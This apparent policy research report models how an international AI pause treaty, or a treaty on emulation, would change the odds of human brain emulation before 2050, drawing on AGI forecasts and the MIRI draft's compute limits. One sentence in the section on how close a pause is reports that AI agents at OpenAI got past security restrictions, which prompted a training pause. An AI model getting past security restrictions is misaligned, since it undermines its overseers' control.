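A treaty on AI could change the date of human emulation more than a treaty on emulation would, even if it wasn't written with emulation in mind, because most of the chance of an emulation before 2050 seems to depend on AGI doing much of the research. Governments have also started discussing AI with each other, while none is known to be discussing emulation. An AI treaty would deny neuroscientists better AI research tools and might make it illegal to run an emulation. But it wouldn't necessarily cause a delay, because it could also move money and people from AI into brain research.

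### How much of the chance depends on AGI?

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still span decades. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 as the expected date for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a more demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, expects it around 2050. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years of early 2026.

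Suppose $a$ is the chance that AGI arrives in time to help, roughly by the mid-2040s. The chance of an emulation before 2050 is then

$$P = a \times p_{\text{with AGI}} + (1-a) \times p_{\text{without AGI}}$$

Let $a$ be 70%, which is between the Metaculus dates and the surveys. Let the chance of emulation be 4% without AGI, in line with what neuroscientists' answers imply, and 15% with it. The total is about 12%, the working baseline, and nine-tenths of it comes from futures with AGI. These inputs are assumptions chosen to match the baseline, so they can't confirm it, but varying them shows how the total depends on each. The institute's figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Using 40% for $a$ lowers the total to about 8%, most of it still from futures with AGI. If $a$ stays at 70% but the chance of emulation with AGI is 40%, the total rises to 29%, close to the Metaculus forecast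 for emulation. People who disagree about the baseline may therefore disagree mostly about how much AGI would help emulation.

### From superintelligent AI to an emulation

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives the most detailed answer. It assumes that superintelligent AI has removed every obstacle except the physical ones, and lists the steps that would remain.

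| Step | Time needed | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Functional model | 3–12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes 1–3 months to mature, and the work needs two to four batches |
| Test on a mouse | 2–4 months | Researchers must scan a brain, emulate it and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's, perhaps more than once |
| Human scan | 2–4 months | Tissue preparation and imaging, even with thousands of machines working in parallel |

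Each step mostly has to wait for the one before it, and together they take 7 to 20 months. The memo gives about six months as a very optimistic minimum, if simulations can replace most experiments and everything works the first time, and says the work could easily take more than a year. Its opening summary says "several years" without explaining the difference, but its list of steps supports a year or more.

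A three-month scan would take about 64,000 microscopes, four times as many as a one-year scan and far more than exist. The memo treats building the rest as a modest industrial project that could go on while the neurons mature. That is believable if AI can also run factories, but an AGI that could only do computer work would have to wait for people to build the microscopes.

Superintelligent AI probably couldn't avoid the scan either, according to the memo. Emulating a particular person requires petabytes of information spread throughout the brain, and no known signal can carry that much out of living tissue without damaging it. MRI is too coarse, and light scatters before it gets deep enough. X-rays can image preserved tissue without slicing it, but imaging a human brain would take millions of years at present speeds. Another method tags neurons with DNA barcodes, but it would require infecting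 all 86 billion neurons in a living brain, and it doesn't record where each connection is. AI has more room to improve the functional model. It can't make neurons mature faster, but it might find ways to simulate them with much less computation.

Schons doubts that AI's gains would multiply through such a long physical process. He adds that the people who do this work need years of hands-on practice to acquire their skills, and warns that an accurate model may turn out to need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

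The memo's view of the years before AGI largely matches his, and in both accounts the speed of tissue experiments limits progress. Neither account settles how many rounds of testing researchers would need. If AGI arrived in 2035 and quickly led to superintelligent AI, there would be time before 2050 for about 90 rounds at two months each. Slow tissue alone would push emulation past 2050 only if the work needed roughly that many rounds.

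Schons's molecular labels could cause a longer delay. Expansion microscopy can read four to six labels each time it images the tissue, so reading 200 labels would take about 40 passes. Imaging a whole human brain 40 times would take ten years even with 64,000 microscopes. AI might avoid this by inferring most of the labels from a few, but nobody knows whether that would work.

Someone would also have to want an emulation once AGI existed. The 20,000 or so chips needed to run one could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, and according to the memo, purpose-built AI should do better work at a tiny fraction of the cost. The remaining customers would be scientists, people hoping to survive as emulations, and perhaps governments that wanted a human mind for its own sake. In a world made rich by AGI, they might easily find $10 billion. But it might also be that nobody would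 bother, or that AGI would bring disasters that ended such projects. These possibilities make 15% defensible even for someone who accepts the memo's timetable, though expecting plenty of willing customers would justify a higher figure.

### What would an AI pause take away?

Proposals for an international pause have become fairly specific. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presented a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The fullest proposal so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. The agreement would begin with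 the United States and China and could last for decades. It aims to stop AI development before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research.

If such a pause began soon and held, its largest effect would be to delay emulation, because work would proceed at roughly the speed of human researchers using whatever AI tools they already had. The memo puts emulation decades away in that case, and Schons's optimistic date is the late 2040s.

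The loss would be limited, because the draft agreement lets people go on using existing AI models. It also permits specialised systems, which would probably include software that traces neurons through brain images. That software matters because checking a whole brain by hand would take about 300 billion hours at the pace of the experts who corrected a cubic millimetre of human cortex. General models are also becoming useful for research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed that its systems, under human direction, could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. A pause might therefore leave the mapping work with nearly as much AI help as before. But it would remove the prospect of an AI that could work out how neurons change as they learn, which neuroscientists don't yet know how to do.

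The starting date of the pause also affects what governments would need to restrict. Scher and colleagues want to limit training because they think today's models are safe enough to run. They say that if someone had already trained an AI that could automate AI research, governments would have to control the running of models as well. A late pause would therefore leave stronger AI in existence but restrict its use more tightly, and rules on running AI are more likely than rules on training to cover an emulation.

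### Would the draft treaty let an emulation run?

A brain emulation would meet the draft's definition of AI, which is any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. The draft's articles on definitions, training and chips don't mention emulation, and neither does MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which covers all fifteen articles. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, but they made it broad on purpose because a ban on machine learning alone would encourage developers to look for other routes to superintelligence.

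A single emulation running at human speed wouldn't count as superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. But the draft bans superintelligence "by any means", so it would be illegal to enhance an emulation until it was much smarter than a person.

Two numerical limits matter most for an ordinary emulation. One requires any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared facility, open to inspection. A human emulation would need 600 to 2,500 times as many chips. Using chips with more memory wouldn't get around the rule, because the draft counts memory separately and a human brain model would need about 2,000 times the memory limit.

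The other limit is on the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Training runs above $10^{22}$ operations need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and runs above $10^{24}$ are illegal. This limit could apply to emulations even though their wiring comes from a scan, because the draft defines training as any process that optimises an AI's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Fitting a brain model to recordings would clearly qualify. An emulation's own learning might qualify too, since it continually adjusts the strength of the emulation's connections.

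If it does, just running a human emulation would soon break the law. By the memo's estimate, a human emulation needs $3 \times 10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second. At that rate it would pass the approval limit in 3 to 9 hours and the absolute limit in 12 to 39 days. The table compares this with rough estimates for smaller brains, which scale the memo's figures in proportion to the number of neurons.

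| Emulation | Hardware | Time to approval limit | Time to absolute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | A gaming computer, not monitored | Centuries | Never, in practice |
| Mouse | About 8 to 33 chips, around the monitoring limit | 5 to 15 months | 40 to 130 years |
| Human | 10,000 to 40,000 chips, always monitored | 3 to 9 hours | 12 to 39 days |

These limits would unintentionally work much like a staged rule on emulation, with flies unregulated, mice on the borderline and humans effectively forbidden. A lawyer could object that a brain forming memories isn't "optimising" anything. A frozen emulation would also escape the limit on learning, but this report isn't about when that kind will arrive. Wrongly assuming that an emulation is exempt would be a serious risk, because under the draft anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.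 The possible responses range from sanctions to, as a last resort, military action.

The treaty could allow emulation. Its technical body could exempt medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, although the United States and China could each veto an exemption. Exempt facilities would still have to prove that their chips weren't doing prohibited work. The technical body could also restrict how quickly chips exchange data, because large training runs depend on fast connections. Emulations depend on them too, and Schons attributes the slowness of the Fudan simulation more to slow communication between chips than to a lack of computing power.

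The draft therefore covers emulation without naming it, and would require the consent of both superpowers for a human emulation. This pushes the date later only if the treaty is still in force when somebody is ready to run an emulation. The treaty's restrictions on research into more efficient AI chips would have an earlier effect, because they would keep emulations expensive.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes an international agency that would oversee both the training and the running of AI, with legally binding limits on computing. If the plan's definition of AI included emulations, regulators would not need to decide whether an emulation's learning counts as training. Whether a human emulation was legal would depend on how high the agency set the limit, which it could lower as algorithms improved.

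### Where would the money and people go?

An AI pause could also bring emulation forward. Emulation receives perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. If a pause redirected $200 million to emulation, one-thousandth of $200 billion in AI funding, emulation's funding would grow several times over. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If 500 of them moved into emulation, they would double the number of people working on it directly.

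Governments might even encourage AI researchers who lost their jobs to the limits to move into brain research, which would be an obvious place for them. As a precedent for enforcing research limits, MIRI cites the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't build weapons for someone else. A pause would also free the chips that companies now use for training, which could make large brain simulations cheaper for a few years, before limits on chip research began to matter.

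Some of the interest would come from people who still wanted a more powerful kind of mind. They could start with an emulation of a trustworthy person and gradually enhance it. This plan has little chance if AI advances freely, because ordinary AI systems would be more capable and easier to improve. According to the memo, it is unlikely without a global moratorium. The MIRI draft would forbid the enhancement but not necessarily the initial emulation, so investors might fund the emulation in the hope that the rules would change.

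New money would take a long time to have much effect. According to the memo, the field probably couldn't absorb a billion dollars quickly, because new laboratories take years to build and staff. AI researchers would be useful for tracing neurons and fitting models, but they couldn't replace the people who prepare tissue. A pause on advanced AI would achieve little if it lasted only two years, but fifteen years could be enough to train a generation of specialists.

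Officials enforcing an AI pause might see this shift as a threat, fearing that a half-finished emulation would mainly help AI developers. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this concern about any project that solves between 5% and 95% of the problems. Scher and colleagues would allow restrictions on AI research to expand to new approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. If the treaty's technical body accepted the post's argument, it could restrict research on how the brain learns, just when that research had gained new funding. The body would have little reason to do so under the memo's estimates, in which spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day because modern AI has taken so little from neuroscience. But that figure is based on past experience, and a pause that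 stopped ordinary AI research would make ideas from the brain more valuable.

### Later or earlier overall?

The net effect depends mainly on when AGI would have arrived without the pause. If AGI would have arrived in 2035, a pause from 2030 until after 2050 would deprive emulation research of up to fifteen years of AI help by 2050. Extra money and staff are unlikely to make up for that, since even Schons's optimistic schedule for human researchers ends in the late 2040s. In this case the pause would delay emulation whether or not the treaty covered emulation research.

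If AGI wouldn't have arrived until 2060 anyway, the same pause removes little that could have helped emulation before 2050, and emulation research still gains the redirected money and talent. Emulation then comes sooner if the treaty exempts it. If the treaty covers emulation, researchers may make more progress than they otherwise would but be unable to run the result legally.

Given current AGI forecasts, the first case is more likely, so a long AI pause would probably delay emulation. Anyone who wants to delay both AI and emulation still has reason to want the treaty to name emulation. A clause requiring permission for human-scale brain models would settle the argument about learning and training, and would block the one case in which an AI pause speeds up emulation. An explicit exemption would instead allow such models, and might appeal to governments that wanted emulation for medicine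 or as a safer alternative to other AI.

### How close is an AI pause?

As of October 2026, no binding international limit on AI training or computing exists. The employees' petition that Clark reported, "Pacing the Frontier", doesn't commit anyone to stop work. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI.

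A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) says the next exchange is due by November. Most recently, on 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

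Companies have gone further on their own, but only briefly so far. In September, after its agents got past security restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause training and some other work on its most capable models. It intends to resume once it is confident in additional safeguards. A pause of weeks or months at one company would hardly delay emulation, because its competitors would continue and the models it had already built would still exist.

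MIRI's suggested route to a treaty begins with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each country starts tracking its own chips. The two governments then set up secure channels between senior officials and give advance notice of large training runs. They negotiate limits they can verify only after that. The new incident channel resembles part of the second stage, so reaching the computing caps that could affect emulation would still take at least one difficult negotiation. MIRI argues that a crisis or a surge of public support could speed this up.

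The memo puts the chance of a world with both useful emulations and a global AI moratorium at 1%. It multiplies two guesses:

- a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for AI safety, because copies of particular trusted people would offer something that nothing cheaper could;
- a 10% chance that, if so, international politics would permit a moratorium.

For the date of emulation, the second 10% is more useful than the 1%, because it is a rough guess at how likely governments are to agree on a moratorium at all. The 1% doesn't measure the chance of a human emulation before 2050 or of an AI moratorium. A moratorium could delay emulation even if emulations had no value for AI safety, and people might build an emulation for reasons unrelated to safety. The memo calls its framework deliberately very stylised, and its guess about a moratorium assumes that emulations have turned out to be useful.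 The talks of September 2026 are too recent to show whether that guess should be higher.

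## By how much could coordinated policy lower the odds?

In Sandberg's model, a worldwide ten-year halt to all the work behind emulation would nearly eliminate the chance that emulation arrives before 2050. But governments may never agree to a halt, or it may collapse after they do. Using guesses that seem reasonable to me for how likely each is, the expected reduction is only about one to three percentage points.

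The main calculation uses the figures below. "Sourced" figures come from Sandberg's paper, "interpolated" ones lie between his published dates, and "assumed" ones are illustrative values that no study has measured.

| Figure | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival before 2040, if emulation ever arrives | 2.4% | Sourced |
| Chance of arrival by 2053, if it ever arrives | 25% | Sourced |
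| Chance of arrival before 2050, if it ever arrives | about 20% | Interpolated |
| Length of the freeze | 10 years | Assumed |
| Chance each year that the agreement collapses | 3% or 10% | Assumed |
| Chance that governments adopt it at all | 20% | Assumed |

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a 10% guess for a moratorium on AI, which is the only published comparison for the last figure. Governments would give up much less under an emulation treaty, so 20% seems defensible, but 5% would be too.

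### Which step to delay

An emulation arrives when the last of its steps is finished. If a policy delays hardware, scanning and neuroscience by $d_h$, $d_s$ and $d_n$ years, the new date is

$$T_{\text{policy}} = \max(T_h + d_h,\ T_s + d_s,\ T_n + d_n)$$

Suppose that hardware would be ready in 2048, scanning in 2038 and neuroscience in 2044. (These dates are invented.)

| Ten-year delay to | Hardware | Scanning | Neuroscience | Emulation arrives |
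|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2048 | 2038 | 2044 | 2048 |
| Scanning | 2048 | 2048 | 2044 | 2048 |
| Neuroscience | 2048 | 2038 | 2054 | 2054 |
| All three | 2058 | 2048 | 2054 | 2058 |

Delaying scanning by ten years does not change the arrival date here, because scanning had ten years to spare. Delaying neuroscience by ten years postpones arrival by only six years, to 2054, because neuroscience would have been ready four years before the hardware.

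Alstott advised researchers to look for the bottleneck early, because work on it affects the date of emulation immediately. A government that wants to delay emulation also needs to identify the bottleneck, so that it can slow work on it. Only noisy forecasts are available, but Alstott argued that even these can identify bottlenecks.

A ban on running human-scale emulations adds a fourth date to the rule, the year the ban ends or somebody breaks it. In this example, a ban that collapsed in 2047 would cause no delay.

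### A perfect ten-year freeze

A straight line between Sandberg's 2040 and 2053 figures gives the chance before 2050:

$$2.4 + \frac{10}{13} \times (25 - 2.4) \approx 20\%$$

The real curve probably bends upwards over those years, which is why the baseline calculation used 18%. The difference is too small to matter here.

If every step stopped for ten years and then resumed at its old pace, emulation would arrive ten years later. Only arrivals due before 2040 would still come before 2050, so the chance of emulation by then would fall from 20% to 2.4%, a cut of about 17 points. If we include the fifth of Sandberg's runs that never produce an emulation, the chance would fall from about 16% to 2%, a cut of 14 points.

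In his model, a ten-year freeze on laboratory work could lower the odds by at most 17 points, because a treaty on emulation would not stop companies from making better chips for AI, games and phones. In the runs where hardware is the last step, the freeze would therefore delay emulation by less than ten years, and sometimes not at all.

A rough lower estimate of the reduction is about 7.5 percentage points. This assumes that a laboratory freeze would have its full effect in the 43% of Sandberg's runs where scanning or neuroscience finishes last, and no effect in the others. The true figure in his model is probably higher, because those runs should make up more than 43% of the arrivals before 2050. Sandberg notes that they tend to produce emulations earlier than runs limited by hardware.

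Current evidence suggests moving the estimate further towards 17. Zanichelli and colleagues describe today's brain models as "severely data-constrained". Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once in enough detail to detect each spike. Passive recordings alone often can't determine a model's parameters, so researchers also need to switch particular neurons on or off and measure the response. Those experiments need live animals, ethical approval and, usually, public money, all of which governments control.

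Schons's figures show how far brain recording has to go. In the 1980s researchers could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. Now they can sample a million cells 20 times a second. Recording a whole human brain would take about 17 trillion measurements a second, which is 860,000 times the current rate. If progress continued at the average pace of the past 40 years, reaching that rate would take another 55 years. Researchers hope to avoid the need for such recordings by inferring activity from structure, but that method also needs years of experiments to develop and check.

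If laboratory work finishes last in 80% of cases instead of 43%, the same rough method gives a cut of about 14 percentage points. The 80% is an assumption, but I think it describes the field better than Sandberg's split does.

### How long would an agreement last?

If an agreement has the same chance $h$ of collapsing each year, the chance that it lasts $n$ years is $(1-h)^n$.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Ten-year freeze holds | Ban from 2030 to 2050 holds |
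|---|---|---|
| 3% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% |

A ban with a 10% risk of failing each year has only about a one-in-eight chance of lasting twenty years. The record of restraint on other technologies is too short and too mixed to show which row is more realistic.

Allowing for the chance that governments never adopt the freeze gives

$$\text{expected cut} = 0.20 \times 0.74 \times 17.4 \approx 2.6 \text{ points}$$

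At a 10% yearly chance of collapse, the expected cut is 1.2 points.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that a freeze that collapses has no effect. A research freeze that lasts six years still delays the field by six years. If the odds rise in a straight line between Sandberg's dates, each full year of delay lowers them by about 1.7 percentage points. Counting those years raises the expected reduction from 2.6 to 3.0 points if the yearly risk of collapse is 3%, and by more, from 1.2 to 2.0 points, if the risk is 10%.

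A ban on the final run, by contrast, counts only if it lasts until 2050, because research would continue while it was in force. If governments adopted it in 2030 and it held, it would prevent nearly all of the 20% (19.8 points), so its expected reduction is $0.20 \times 0.54 \times 19.8$, or about 2.2 points. At a yearly risk of 10%, that drops to 0.5 points.

Governments could improve those odds by adopting the ban in 2040, since it would then need to last only ten years. It would miss the 2.4% of emulations that arrive before 2040, and its expected cut would be 2.6 points, the same as for the research freeze. But if governments wait, a working mouse emulation might appear first, which would make agreement harder to reach.

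The yearly risk probably wouldn't stay constant either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause on frontier AI between two rival countries. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years a secret effort could catch up in 5.74 months. The other country would then have less time to respond, so deterring cheating would take more monitoring. In Gan's example, both countries gain enough to pay for that monitoring only until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

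Gan chose the inputs for illustration, and a human emulation would take much longer to build than the next AI model, so these figures in months don't apply to an emulation treaty. The mechanism probably does, because a country could finish a secret project sooner and hide it more easily as microscopes get faster and chips get cheaper.

If the yearly risk of failure were 1% in the 2030s and 5% in the 2040s, a ban from 2030 to 2050 would have a 54% chance of holding, the same as at a constant 3%. But a ten-year restraint would have a 90% chance of holding in the 2030s and only 60% in the 2040s. So a rising risk favours freezing research early over relying on a ban at the end.

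There is also an argument that the risk would fall. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* points out that temporary bans tend to become permanent, because the coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban is due to end, while the industry that opposed it has lost money and influence. I find this convincing for national laws in countries with no emulation industry, but much less so for a treaty between rivals, which can collapse if one member leaves.

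### Countries outside the agreement

Research can continue in countries that don't join, and projects can move there. This is called leakage. Emulation arrives when the first country succeeds:

$$T = \min(T_{\text{members}},\ T_{\text{outsiders}})$$

Suppose the members would achieve emulation in 2046 without a freeze and in 2056 with one. If outsiders would achieve it in 2052, the freeze delays emulation by six years, to 2052, despite the leakage. If outsiders would achieve it in 2049, the freeze delays emulation by three years, but not past 2050. Leakage therefore affects the 2050 odds only if an outsider could finish before then.

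For a rough idea of how likely that is, Caviola and Saad asked where most digital minds would come from ten years after the first one. The average answers were 43% for the United States, 31% for China, 12% for Europe and 15% for everywhere else. The question assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system, so applying the answers to emulation is a guess. If they are about right for emulation too, an agreement between the United States, China and Europe would leave out about 15% of the risk, and the 17-point cut would shrink to about 15 points. Without China, the agreement would leave out 45% of the risk, and the cut would be 9.5 points.

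Outsiders might struggle on their own, though. In Gan's model, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, so it slows down as it catches up with a leader that has stopped. That percentage follows from Gan's assumptions and nobody has measured it, but small brain-mapping programmes rely heavily on published connectomes and shared software. Members would stop releasing both under a complete freeze, but under a staged rule they would still release new connectomes and software from their work on flies and mice.

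Some of Caviola and Saad's participants worried that members would feel pressure to break the rules to keep up with countries that stayed out. If that pressure raised the agreement's yearly chance of collapse from 3% to 10%, the expected cut would shrink from 2.6 to 1.2 points, a slightly larger loss than leaving China out would cause directly.

### Catching up after a freeze ends

A ten-year freeze delays emulation by ten years only if the field resumes at its old pace. It might go faster, because computing and other tools would have improved in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyzes this effect for AI. A lab that resumes after a pause has more computing power than it would have had at the same stage without one. Its next milestone is delayed by the full length of the pause, but its final milestone is delayed by less.

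If emulation researchers regained five of the ten years lost to the freeze, the chance of emulation before 2050 would be about 11%. The freeze would then cut the chance by 9 points instead of 17.

Such a rebound has little historical precedent. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause followed by unusually fast growth, and found one case, the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted record attempts in 1939. Engineers then developed jet engines for aircraft, and in 1963 someone put one in a car. Records rose very quickly for the next two years, though not quite back to the old trend. AI Impacts suggests that rebounds are rare because investors and skilled people leave a field during a ban, and that a ban on AI would also reduce the demand that funds the development of better chips.

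That last reason doesn't apply to emulation, because emulation researchers buy hardly any chips. Emulation is more like the record-breaking cars, which used engines that other people were paying to improve. So I expect chips, microscopes and AI tracing software would all improve during a freeze on emulation. But losing researchers would matter more than in most fields, because so few people work on emulation.

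Better chips would bring the first emulation forward only if hardware were the last requirement to be met. Otherwise, they would only make copies cheaper. In Sandberg's more extreme runs where hardware is not the last requirement, a million dollars pays for billions of emulations from the start.

This affects the 2050 odds if a freeze runs from 2030 to 2040, but not if it lasts until 2050, because then no time is left to catch up.

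### Other baselines

The answer depends heavily on when emulation is forecast to arrive without restraint. The next table repeats the calculation for four baselines, all with 20% adoption and a 3% yearly risk of collapse. Except in the Sandberg row, the chances before 2050 are judgements based on published dates, and the chances after a freeze are assumptions.

| Baseline | Chance before 2050 | After a perfect freeze, 2030–2040 | Expected cut from freeze | Expected cut from ban on running, 2030–2050 |
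|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 3% | 1% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Sandberg | 20% | 2.4% | 2.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Early | 40% | 5% | 5.2 points | 4.4 points |
| AGI arrives first | 15% | 14% | 0.1 points | 1.6 points |

The late baseline comes from the neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues. If they are right, the odds of human brain emulation before 2050 are already close to zero, so policy can hardly lower them.

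For the early baseline, I treated Schons's optimistic date of the late 2040s as fairly likely. Most of the probability then falls just before 2050, where even a short freeze could push emulation past that date. A freeze would do less under the Metaculus forecast, which gives about a 31% chance before 2050 but puts most of it before 2042. If that part is spread evenly from 2026, about 22% falls before 2040, too early for a ten-year delay to push past 2050, so a perfect ten-year freeze would cut the chance by only 9 points. Two people who both expect emulation early can therefore disagree about whether a ten-year freeze is worth having.

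When AGI arrives first, freezing emulation research in the 2030s achieves almost nothing. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that if AGI were ten years away, everything the emulation field did before then, at a cost of $600 million, would save only about two months afterwards. Stopping that work would therefore cost a later project about two months. With AGI already available when the freeze ended in 2040, researchers might finish an emulation by 2042. A ban on running emulations does better, because it still blocks the final step, provided it lasts until 2050. (Limits on AI itself would affect this baseline in another way, by making AGI arrive later.)

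Most of the working baseline of 12% comes from futures with AGI, so a freeze that ended in 2040 would lower it by less than two points even if every country obeyed. A perfect ban on running emulations that lasted until 2050 would remove all 12 points. After allowing for the chances that the ban is never adopted or later collapses, the expected cut is 1.3 points, or 1.1 if 15% of the risk lies outside the agreement. **On these assumptions, trying for a treaty lowers the odds from about 12% to about 11%.** If the treaty were certain to be adopted but had the same risks of collapse and leakage, the odds would fall to between 6% and 7%.

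### Which input matters most?

The next table starts from the 2.6-point estimate for a ten-year freeze and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Less favourable value | Expected cut | More favourable value | Expected cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption | 5% | 0.6 | 50% | 6.4 |
| Baseline | AGI first | 0.1 | Early | 5.2 |
| Yearly chance of collapse | 10% | 1.2 | 1% | 3.1 |
| Steps frozen | Laboratory work only, Sandberg's split | 1.1 | Every step | 2.6 |
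| Catching up after the freeze | Five years regained | 1.3 | None | 2.6 |
| Risk outside the agreement | 45% | 1.4 | None | 2.6 |
| Credit for a freeze that collapses | None | 2.6 | For each year it held | 3.0 |

The chance of adoption affects the estimate most and the baseline almost as much, though this order depends partly on how wide I made the ranges. The estimate multiplies the factors for adoption, collapse and leakage, so halving the chance of adoption has the same effect on the estimate as halving the chance of avoiding collapse. Adoption ranks first because nobody has good grounds for choosing 5% over 50%, whereas most reasonable values for the risk of collapse give results within two points of each other.

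The calculation also treats these inputs as independent, but governments are more likely to act if emulation looks close. Suppose the 12% baseline is an average over two scenarios. In the first, which is 25% likely, research is fast and emulation has a 40% chance of arriving before 2050. In the second, research is slow and the chance is under 3%. If the probability of a ban is 20% in both scenarios, the expected cut is 1.3 points, as before. If it is 50% when research is fast and 10% when it is slow, the overall probability of a ban is still 20%, but the expected cut rises to 2.8 points because the ban is more often in place when it is needed.

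Cheating is also most tempting when research goes quickly. If the fast world's ban began in 2038, after a mouse emulation, and had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 28% chance of lasting until 2050. The expected cut would then be about 1.5 points, and the ban would lose most of the advantage of acting on a visible threat. Better inspections could recover some of that advantage by lowering the risk of collapse. If the risk were 3% a year, the same late ban would have a 69% chance of lasting until 2050, and the expected cut would be about 3.6 points.
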